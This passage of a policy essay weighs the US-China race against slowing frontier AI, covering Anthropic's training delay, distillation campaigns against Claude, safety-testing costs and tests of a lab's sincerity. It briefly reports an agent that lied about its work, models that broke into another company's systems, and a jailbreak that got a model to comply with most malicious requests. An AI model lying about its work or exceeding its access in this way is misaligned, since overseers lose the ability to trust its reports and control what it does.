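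Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and leads others to do both. On this view the trade-off is bad, because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for what it is racing towards. Amodei also admits that a company can set an example without being first, though with less force. This weakens the case for leading, since a lab in second place could keep much of its influence and put less pressure on everyone else.

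### A six-week delay

In the November essay, Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next pretraining run "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz reported that Anthropic was prepared to delay the run further if needed.

The AI Futures Project estimated with its forecasting model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continued. Its staff could keep improving algorithms and existing models, and the delayed model can use whatever they find.

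The two descriptions are compatible. Customers may get the next model six weeks late, which could cost Anthropic sales, while the most dangerous systems arrive almost on schedule. The delay should be judged by whether Anthropic's security and alignment work are better by January, since postponing those systems was not the main purpose.

A six-week delay does little to slow the race, but it also reduces a lab's research lead only slightly, so the fear of being overtaken is a weak reason to refuse such a delay.

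Some readers doubted that it was a sacrifice. One commenter on the post by StanislavKrym suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the company were using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. A third pointed out that Anthropic had also moved many researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety, which would be hard to fake. A larger slowdown would require the labs to act together, and Amodei thinks that even then they could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

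## The argument that slowing down would hand the lead to China

A US law could make every American lab slow down together, so that none of them would need to fear falling behind the others. The fear of falling behind China would remain, because the law would not bind Chinese labs. If American labs can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, someone has to determine how far ahead they are and in which areas.

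### Four kinds of lead

A country can lead in AI by having the best model, the most computing power, the widest use of AI in its economy, or the most effective military use. It can be ahead on one of these and behind on another.

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap of between 4 and 14 months. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that V4, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two with private questions.

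The size of the American lead over China depends on the test. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. But the British and American government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest frontier models at cyberattacks.

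Percentages can make the gap sound smaller than it is. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, gives scores on Epoch AI's index of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, which is also a gap of 3%. But the best American score had been only about 142 in January 2025 and had since risen by roughly 1.2 points a month, so the five-point gap amounted to about four months of American progress.

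Other estimates fall in a similar range. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla study that put downloadable Chinese models about four months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that Chinese labs might fall as much as nine months behind. Seven months is a reasonable working figure, though it leaves out models that labs on either side have not released.

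The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They used the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power its computers could draw, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably there. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

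The estimate for Horinger is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the top of that range in early 2028, which would still be only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Two sites can't represent two countries, but Huawei also trails Nvidia in overall production. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Chinese labs have more computing power than Huawei supplies, since they also use smuggled American chips and rent others in Southeast Asia.

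Well-informed people disagree about which country is ahead in adopting AI. Scott Alexander expects China to do best at applying it, because China already leads in most advanced manufacturing and its government can override objections about job losses. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the rate of American ones. Military use is even harder for outsiders to measure, because armies don't publish benchmark scores.

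Slowing down affects these four leads differently. A lab that postpones a training run gives up some of its lead in models but keeps its chips. Factories, hospitals and armies can go on learning to use the models they already have.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, sets out the argument. It expects AI that transforms the economy and the balance of power to arrive by 2028. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and AI could take over much of that work. It could also find flaws in an enemy's software, coordinate drones, and speed up research on chips and other technologies with military uses. The paper expects a government to be able to field some new military abilities "in weeks, not years". Had a Chinese lab built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance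 to use it against American infrastructure.

In May, Anthropic thought American models were at least several months ahead of China's. It wanted to extend that lead to between 12 and 24 months, partly for safety reasons. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate.

The paper also gives evidence that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a CAISI test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are about misuse and don't show which country's models are more likely to escape their makers' control. Precautions also vary among Chinese labs. Z.ai, for example, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for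 two weeks so that defenders could use it first.

Anthropic asks governments for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and support for American AI exports. It does not ask for American labs to train models faster or test them less. A reader can accept every premise about the Chinese Communist Party and still conclude that the remedy is to slow China down.

Amodei's essays on pacing depend on this distinction. In them, a lead over China is time the labs can use for safety work. People who oppose any slowdown because it would shrink the lead are making a different argument. A lead of any length gives the labs no extra time for safety work if they may never let it shrink.

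### Critics of the race

Ding criticized the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding mainly objects to its timetable, having heard since 2017 that transformative AI is two years away. In January 2025, Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic's date had since become 2028.

Ding also expects AI to spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, more than through new weapons. Even at OpenAI, a team of three engineers that built a product without writing any code by hand spent every Friday, for a time, cleaning up after the AI. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a few months' lead in models matters much less. The drawbacks of chip controls then matter more, because China has time to build its own chip industry.

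The objection about the timetable has become less convincing. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, and even a year's delay would leave the forecast date close. One of Ding's readers complained that the post barely considered AI that speeds up its own development. The point about adoption is stronger, because armies and hospitals have not begun adopting technology twice as fast. Hacking is an exception, for both governments and criminal gangs. Ding accepts that the claim about Mythos is partly valid, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a lab to tell the government about flaws its model had found.

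In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing towards superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help to start one. That year, Alexander similarly thought Beijing was content to stay a year or two behind in models while it put AI into factories, robots and drones. If so, the Chinese government probably does not expect superintelligence soon.

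This evidence is about intentions, which can change faster than factories can. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. People who feel that way may well decide to race, whatever they intended in 2025.

Two other works dispute the idea that winning would make a country safe. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that countries are giving up safety rules for leads that last only months, and that each country's deregulation encourages others to deregulate. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman start from the premise that the first superintelligence would bring decisive military power. A government that believed this and saw its rival about to succeed would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack that rival first.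 Anyone who uses the premise to justify speed therefore has to take the risk of war into account.

### The missile gap and the Soviet bomb

Americans have misjudged a rival's progress before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that it might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, the agencies used spy satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

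Khrushchev's boasting had contributed to the mistake, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, had favoured the highest estimates. Analysts had also estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build without knowing how many the government had decided to build. Ó hÉigeartaigh's question about China is also about what a government has decided to do. Satellite photographs are useful again too, because anyone who claims that China is about to overtake America in computing power has to explain what Cottier and Bye saw at Horinger.

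The Soviet atomic bomb is a case where the rival was real. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. It was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on from the Los Alamos laboratory. Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without this help, but it probably saved them a year or two.

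China's position in AI models, though not in chips, looks more like the Soviet Union's in 1949, when it tested its first atomic bomb, than in 1961, when American intelligence found that it had far fewer missiles than feared. Anyone can test Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4, so there is no need to infer their quality from indirect evidence. But the United States lost its nuclear monopoly early because spies passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, not because it worked too slowly. A faster American programme would have given the spies more to copy.

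### What followers gain from a release

American labs now make their models' answers available for followers to copy. A follower can train its own model on those answers, or have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described both methods. DeepSeek, for example, had asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, which produced material for teaching another model to reason.

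| Company Anthropic accused | Exchanges with Claude | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

The June figure comes from a letter to two senators, reported in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic said people linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts over about six weeks. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the accusation.

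Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but the labs bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A release gives Chinese labs a better model to copy, sometimes within a day, which counts against the argument that the United States must release models quickly because of China. This copying should be counted among the harms of release, and withholding a model avoids most of this harm. Alibaba's campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, when only Anthropic's selected partners had Mythos Preview, so the 28.8 million exchanges presumably came from weaker models. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, the same accounts could have copied it.

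The US government has treated China as a reason to withhold models, restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June out of fear that Chinese military intelligence might use them. On its own, the argument for staying ahead of China favours a lab that keeps its best model secret and uses it to build the next one. The public would then have no time to adapt to the model, and the lab would have the concentrated power that worries Patel.

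Release could still help the United States compete. Sales pay for chips, and a country that can't buy a good American model may buy a Chinese one and come to rely on it in its offices and armed forces. Anthropic wants governments to promote American exports partly for this reason. But having more customers in more countries also makes resellers harder to detect, so promoting exports makes distillation harder to prevent. And customers abroad, like teachers and employers, can use a model that is six months old.

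### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

The more followers rely on American releases, the more they lose when American labs withhold models, but nobody has a good measurement of that reliance. Just Security concluded that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". The essay *America First* says Kimi K3 is certainly borrowing something from American models. It cites a rough breakdown by the independent researcher Gavin Leech, with the caveat that it's unclear how confident Leech would be in the numbers. It also credits Chinese labs with several techniques that American labs have since adopted. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, acknowledges that benchmark scores can't separate China's own advances from borrowed ones.

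It is hard to tell from the number of exchanges how much they helped each company. MiniMax made more than 80 times as many as DeepSeek, yet in May CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek may have needed less help or got more of it elsewhere. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions too.

Chinese labs also have a good reason to be inventive. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the maker of the GLM models, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Labs with so much less computing power have to use it more efficiently. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models. Chinese labs do depend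 on American models, but it would be very risky to base policy on the assumption that they would stall without them.

### What safety testing costs

Alexander's November 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated how much safety rules would shrink the American lead. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These would mainly require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, test whether their models can help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

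Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, which already did similar tests, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a lab to do the same work. Training a future model might cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at the labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested an estimate of 1% of training costs. Alexander thought the next round of demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%.

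He put the American advantage in computing power at tenfold, which he thought was worth one to two years. If safety rules add 2% to the cost of training, the advantage falls to about 9.8-fold. The loss can be turned into time by assuming that every doubling of the advantage is worth the same number of months. An advantage of R times is then worth

t = T × log₁₀ R

where T is the 12 to 24 months that a tenfold advantage is worth. For R = 9.8, t is about 99.1% of T, so the rules cost between three and six days.

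The same formula can be used to estimate how much of its lead the United States would lose by selling advanced chips to China. Alexander cited an estimate that one proposal would cut the American advantage to about twofold, which would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. He complained that some of the people warning most loudly that safety rules would lose the race also supported those sales.

The measured lead in models is shorter than Alexander's one to two years, so the next table compares several precautions against a seven-month lead.

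| Precaution | Most time it could cost | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting rules, at 2% of training costs | 3 to 6 days | 1.5 to 3% |
| One 14-day wait before a model helps with research | 14 days | 7% |
| One six-week delay to a training run | 42 days | 20% |
| One 90-day wait | 90 days | 42% |
| One-year pause | 365 days | 171% |

The three middle rows overstate how much of the lead would be lost to a delay, because they are calculated as if all research stops during the delay, when some continues. But every new model brings another waiting period, and several of them could add up to a good part of the lead.

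Alexander's 1% figure could be too low without changing his conclusion. Precautions would have to double the cost of training, an increase 50 times the 2% he allowed, to use up 3.6 to 7 months of the lead. He also thought it was too early to tell whether safety rules would shrink the lead or lengthen it. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect their models' weights, and good protection also keeps out Chinese spies. Tags that report a chip's location would help police a treaty and make smuggling harder.

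But the 1% figure covers only tests and paperwork, and it shouldn't be quoted for anything larger. It doesn't apply to holding back a finished model for months until its filters work, to capping the share of computing power that may go into capabilities research, or, least of all, to a long pause.

### Where the argument is strongest

The argument that pacing would hand the lead to China is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone. Even then, the present gap is not a measure of how long such a pause could last. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. They distinguish the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American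 models in research.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that American progress stops, that the lead is G months, and that a share d of Chinese progress depends on new American progress. Chinese labs then gain 1 − d months on the Americans in every month of the pause, and draw level after

G / (1 − d)

months. With a lead of seven months, that is 7 months if d is zero, 10 if d is 0.3 and 14 if d is 0.5. The longer times are optimistic, because Chinese labs could go on copying the American models already on sale and would feel the lack of new ones only as they caught up. They become more realistic if American labs get better at blocking distillation during the pause. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may explain a lot of Chinese capability and looks comparatively easy to fix.

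Even if China caught up during a pause, it would not necessarily take a lasting lead, because American companies would still have far more chips and could use them when the pause ended. That is less reassuring if AI is by then doing most of the research, since a few months might decide who stays ahead. A pause of a year or more by the United States alone would be a serious gamble on the size of d and on how fast AI can improve itself.

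However, most people who want a pause want a mutual one, as Alexander points out, and even the campaign group Pause AI asks mainly for a treaty that China would also sign. The objection to a treaty is that it might be impossible to verify, which is a real difficulty but a different one from handing China the lead. If no deal with China could be reached, tilmanr and Schaeffer would still want American companies to pace themselves.

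People also disagree about how to reach an agreement with China. Anthropic thinks talks on safety go best when the United States is far ahead. Ding replies that the chip controls needed to get far ahead would undermine those talks. Alexander notes that people in China are also debating whether their country can put safety first without losing to America, and that American caution might strengthen those who think it can.

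## How to tell a sincere safety reason from a motivated one

A lab that warns against falling behind China may be right about China, but it may also earn more if it releases its next model sooner. Each argument against holding back supports something that a company competing for customers would probably want to do anyway. This doesn't prove bad faith, but outsiders have to take some of a company's claims on trust, and how much they should trust those claims depends partly on why the company makes them.

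### Four ways to give a reason

Suppose that a company releases a model and explains that hospitals need it to find flaws in their software. Its managers could be doing any of four things:

- They are giving a sincere reason if they looked at the evidence fairly, concluded that hospitals need the model, and would have waited if they had found otherwise.
- They are lying if they believe that hospitals don't need the model but want others to think so.
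- They are engaged in motivated reasoning if their wish to release the model made them look harder for evidence that hospitals need it than for evidence against. They now believe the argument and haven't noticed how they came to believe it.
- They are giving a true reason that is not the operative one if hospitals do need the model, but the managers would have released it on the same day anyway. Every word of the explanation is accurate, yet it misleads people about why the company acted.

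A reason usually affected a decision if the decision would have been different without it. This test fails when either of two reasons would have been enough. A company whose filters failed and which is also short of chips would delay a launch for either reason, but may mention only the filters. People within a company may also have different reasons. The safety staff may care about hospitals while the executive who sets the date is thinking about a rival's launch, so it is often more useful to ask what led to the decision than what "the company" believes.

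### When the motive matters

A motivated argument can still be sound, so the motive matters mainly for claims that outsiders can't check. For example, a company's estimate of H, the harm that releasing a model would cause, may come from tests that only the company has seen. In the invented example used earlier, public release beat withholding by 5 points with H at 50. That advantage would disappear if the true figure were 55, and a company with a stake in the result can easily make an error of that size through wishful thinking, without lying.

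### How people come to believe what suits them

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) reviewed many experiments and concluded that people can't simply believe whatever they like. Someone who wants to reach a particular conclusion tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and gives up the conclusion if they can't. But the wish biases their search for evidence. For example, people who want to do well at university may remember more of their past successes than their failures. Since each memory is accurate, they feel objective, and they don't realise that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

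Intelligence does little to protect people from motivated reasoning. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) cites studies in which people who did best on tests of reflective and numerical thinking made fewer self-serving errors on neutral questions, but more on charged ones such as gun control. It also notes that convincing yourself helps you convince others. An executive who believes a convenient argument may therefore be more persuasive than a liar, so an earnest manner is poor evidence that the argument is right.

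A series of bargaining experiments measured how a role changes what people believe. In each pair, one person played a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision, and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages about the case, then each guessed how much a judge had awarded on that evidence, with a reward for a close guess. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

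*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs' guesses in the earlier experiments were, on average, almost twice as high as defendants'. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also much more likely to end up in a costly dispute. Stubbornness might have explained this link, by making people both guess in their own favour and refuse to settle, so the researchers ran a version that changed the point at which people learned their roles.

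Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes an experiment in which some people learned their role before they read the case, while others read it, guessed the award and judged what would be fair before learning which side they were on. The researchers expected the second group to be less biased, because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. The second group did settle more often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, say the bias arises because people evaluate information selectively.

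The size of this effect is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment on computers. People who knew their role first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well each hypothesis fits the data, favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful. They found that the drop in settlements came entirely from people giving more weight to the legal arguments for their own side.

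Babcock and colleagues also tested a remedy on 98 business students, who bargained in 49 pairs. Before bargaining, half of the students had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 in this group and $21,783 in the other. Only one pair (4%) in this group failed to settle, compared with nine (35%) in the other. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference, as they expected to see it in their opponents but seemed to think that they were immune.

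Other attempts to correct the bias have failed. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned law students to a side in a mock Supreme Court case. After 40 minutes or less, over 50% of those representing the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with under 20% of those on the other side. A simple intervention did not remove the difference. In a study described by Engel and Glockner (2014) in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, people who investigated a cheating case for either a university or a student were biased towards their own side despite being told to be fair and objective.

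Staff at frontier labs have held their roles for much longer than 40 minutes, and many receive part of their pay in shares. But we can't infer from the experiments how biased they are. The students were assigned sides at random, whereas lab staff chose their employer, some because they already believed its argument.

### Signals that cost something

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a 2023 paper on how developers show good intentions, says that outsiders cannot detect intentions directly. It recommends looking for signals that are hard to send unless they are true, and warns that published ethical principles may be useless for predicting what a company will do.

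The economist Michael Spence brought the theory of such signals into economics in 1973. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) says the theory explains why someone might sensibly take a degree in a field they will probably never work in, since finishing it shows employers that they are capable. The signal works only if people without the ability find the degree too hard to be worth the trouble.

The same condition applies to companies. Let V be what a company gains if outsiders trust it, and let cₛ and cᵢ be what a signal costs a sincere company and an insincere one. The signal tells them apart if

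cₛ < V < cᵢ

Suppose that V is 10. A sincere company might lose 1 by promising to test models before release, since it would have tested them anyway, while an insincere one might lose 4. Both make the promise, so outsiders learn nothing from it. If they gave inspectors the power to delay a launch, the sincere company might lose 6 and the insincere one 15, because inspectors would delay more of the insincere company's launches. Only the sincere company would agree to that. If a signal made both companies lose 8, both would still send it, so a large loss alone doesn't make a signal informative.

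CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished four kinds of costly signal in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The table gives one of the paper's AI examples for each kind, and a way a company might send the signal without meaning it.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | AI example | How a company might fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | Word the commitment so vaguely that nobody can prove a breach |
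| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities | Build facilities that its products needed anyway |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Tools that keep account of how data centres use AI chips | Stop paying when public attention moves on |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it can recover some of the cost later | Investment in models whose workings people can understand | Fund only the work that also improves its products |

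CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may not see costs the way governments do. A minister may regard a delayed launch as a sacrifice when the delay suits the company because its servers are full.

A company can also make its promises difficult or impossible to break. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States might reassure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI against them. It distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which remove the feared option. A lab could do something similar by giving an outside body the power to stop its training runs. Outsiders would then have less need to know whether the lab's current or future managers are sincere.

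The people who receive a signal have motives too. *Price of Peace* (2020), a study of costly signals between countries, found that such signals mainly changed the minds of people who needed reassurance least, so opinion became more polarised. *In the Eye of the Beholder* argues that political leaders sometimes ignore costly signals and pay more attention to less costly but more vivid, personal information. If the same is true of AI, a lab's critics may dismiss a real sacrifice as publicity, while a politician may be persuaded by meeting the lab's chief executive.

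### Six tests

The most direct test is whether the company has ever given up something valuable, such as a customer or a lead, for the safety reason it cites. Anthropic gave up a lead in 2022, when it kept the first Claude from the public and OpenAI launched ChatGPT first.

Another sign of sincerity is whether the company said in advance what would make it change course. Kunda cites experiments in which people judged more carefully if they expected to justify their judgments, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Those people had no stake in the answer, so the results may not carry over fully to a lab that has one. Still, a company that writes down a threshold before it runs its tests has less room to explain away a bad result.

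Another test is whether the company applies its reason when that means slowing down. If society needs time to adapt, the company should sometimes leave a longer gap between models, and if safety depends on feedback, it should sometimes wait for the feedback. A company that cites the argument only when it favours speed probably wants speed for another reason.

Leaks, lawsuits and former employees sometimes reveal whether a company's private reasons match its public ones. A company's claim that it acted to meet the needs of hospitals is more credible if its managers also discussed those needs in messages they expected to stay private. If they discussed only a rival's launch date, the hospitals' needs may have been real but probably didn't decide the matter.

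A fifth test is whether the company pays for evidence that could prove it wrong. Bénabou and Tirole use the term "strategic ignorance" for avoiding information that might be bad news, as when people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free and accurate test. A lab can similarly avoid studying whether its users have adapted to the last model, or it can fund independent researchers to find out and let them publish whatever they find.

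A final test is whether the company would accept the same reason from a rival. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a football game between their universities. Students from each university counted fewer infractions by their own team than the other university's students did. Companies can guard against this bias by agreeing on a standard for release before they know whose model will be judged first.

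Each of the six tests can produce false positives, where a motivated reason passes, and false negatives, where a sincere one fails.

| Test | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Has the reason led to a costly choice? | The company gained more in publicity than it gave up | The reason has not yet called for a sacrifice |
| Did the company state a trigger in advance? | It chose a threshold that no model will reach soon | The danger is too new for anyone to define a good threshold |
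| Does it apply the reason when that means slowing down? | It slowed down when it had nothing ready to launch | Attackers already had the same ability, so waiting would only have hurt defenders |
| Do private and public reasons match? | Managers expected leaks, or had convinced one another | Someone leaked a few blunt messages about money but not the long discussion of safety |
| Does it pay for evidence that could refute it? | It chose friendly researchers or an easy question | The study would have revealed dangerous details or users' private data |
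| Would it accept the reason from a rival? | It wanted the rival's release as a precedent for its own | The rival's safeguards really were worse |

The strength of the evidence from a test depends on how common these errors are. Suppose that 80% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones pass, and that an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. The probability that the company is sincere should then rise to 67% after a pass and fall to 25% after a failure. But companies can learn how to pass, and if 75% of insincere ones do pass, a pass raises the probability only from 50% to 52%. Passing several tests is also weaker evidence than it seems if one well-planned gesture was enough to pass them all.

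### Motivated caution

A company can also have selfish reasons for caution. A frightening warning brings publicity, a demanding rule may burden smaller rivals most, and restricted access lets the developer choose who gets ahead. The same tests apply, except that outsiders should ask whether the company loosens its restrictions when the safety reasons it gave for them favour release.

If a lab with $20 billion in yearly revenue calls for a safety licence that costs $20 million, the fee would be 0.1% of the lab's revenue but all the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million a year. The rule may still be a good one, since a small company can build a dangerous model too. But we can infer little about the lab's sincerity from the proposal unless the lab also supports rules that would burden it more than its rivals, such as a limit on the largest training runs.

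A similar test applies to restricted access. If a lab gives a model only to selected defenders because it fears attacks, it should be willing to let someone else choose the defenders and to state in advance when it will widen access. A lab that mainly wants control would probably resist both.

### One announcement, six results

Suppose a company called Halden releases a model and says that doing so now lets hospitals adapt before stronger models arrive. It also says that its tests found no serious new danger and that it would slow down if the evidence changed.

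| Test | What outsiders find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Costly choice | Halden delayed its previous launch by five weeks because its filters failed, and lost a large customer | Pass |
| Trigger in advance | Halden has never said what evidence would make it slow down | Fail |
| Slowing down | Hospitals need about a year to adapt to each model, but Halden plans to release the next one in four months | Fail |
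| Private and public reasons | In leaked messages, managers discuss hospitals but choose a date one week before a rival's launch | Mixed |
| Paying for evidence | Halden hired outside experts to attack the model and let them publish everything | Pass |
| Same reason from a rival | Halden called a rival reckless for releasing a similar model, with similar safeguards, for the sake of hospitals | Fail |

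Counting the tests Halden passes would not help much, because the results concern different claims. Halden has lost business over a failed filter and paid people to find faults in its model, so there is some reason to trust what it says about danger. Its explanation of the timing is much weaker. Hospitals need a year to adapt to a model, and releases are four months apart, so hospitals could keep up only if two-thirds of what they learned from one model still held for the next. Halden has given no sign of checking this. The hospitals' needs are probably real, but the rival's launch seems to have determined the date.

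Halden may still have been right to release the model, if it helps hospitals and the danger is low. But outsiders shouldn't assume that Halden will wait if hospitals fall behind on repairs. Halden could give them more reason to believe it would wait by promising to hold back its next model until, say, half of the hospitals have repaired the flaws already found, and by letting someone else count how many have done so.

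## What the companies' conduct shows about their reasons

Outsiders can't see everything the managers of a real lab did, so the six tests are harder to apply to real companies than to Halden. OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest public record of promises, leaks and testimony. The record for Google, Meta and xAI is enough to apply only some of the tests.

### Costly choices

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch and paused training twice in 2026. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and delayed a training run. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This counts in the companies' favour, but safety may not have been their only reason for holding back.

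An agent that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI might have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even if it cared only about sales. The August pause in training came after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, which gave OpenAI legal reasons to be careful too. By November, AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

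Anthropic's reputation for caution is worth a lot of money. On 19 November, it began selling shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Even an insincere company might accept a six-week delay to protect such a valuable reputation. But Amodei announced the delay eleven days after the share sale, so he probably didn't mean it as an advertisement for the shares. Anthropic could have made a larger sacrifice by postponing the sale, but chose not to. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

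### OpenAI's promises of 2023

In its February 2023 statement on AGI, OpenAI described several limits on its own conduct. Some were promises, others were only principles, and almost none included a number or a date.

| What OpenAI wrote | What had happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It would change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted | It restricted, delayed or cancelled particular models, but never set out how it would recognise such a shift | Partly kept |
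| Companies like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems | Outsiders tested many of its models, on terms OpenAI agreed to | Partly kept |
| The ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase | It published no agreed measure of the ratio | Impossible to check |
| Its charter has a clause about assisting other organisations instead of racing them late in the development of AGI | It had not publicly invoked the clause | Untested |
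| A cap on shareholders' returns reduces the incentive to deploy something catastrophic | It abolished the cap in 2025 | Withdrawn |

OpenAI strengthened its commitment to audits and then weakened it. In its December 2023 safety framework, OpenAI said independent third parties would audit its test results. In the April 2025 version, it promised outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities only where it thought a launch warranted it and evaluators were available. OpenAI could therefore release a model without outside evaluation.

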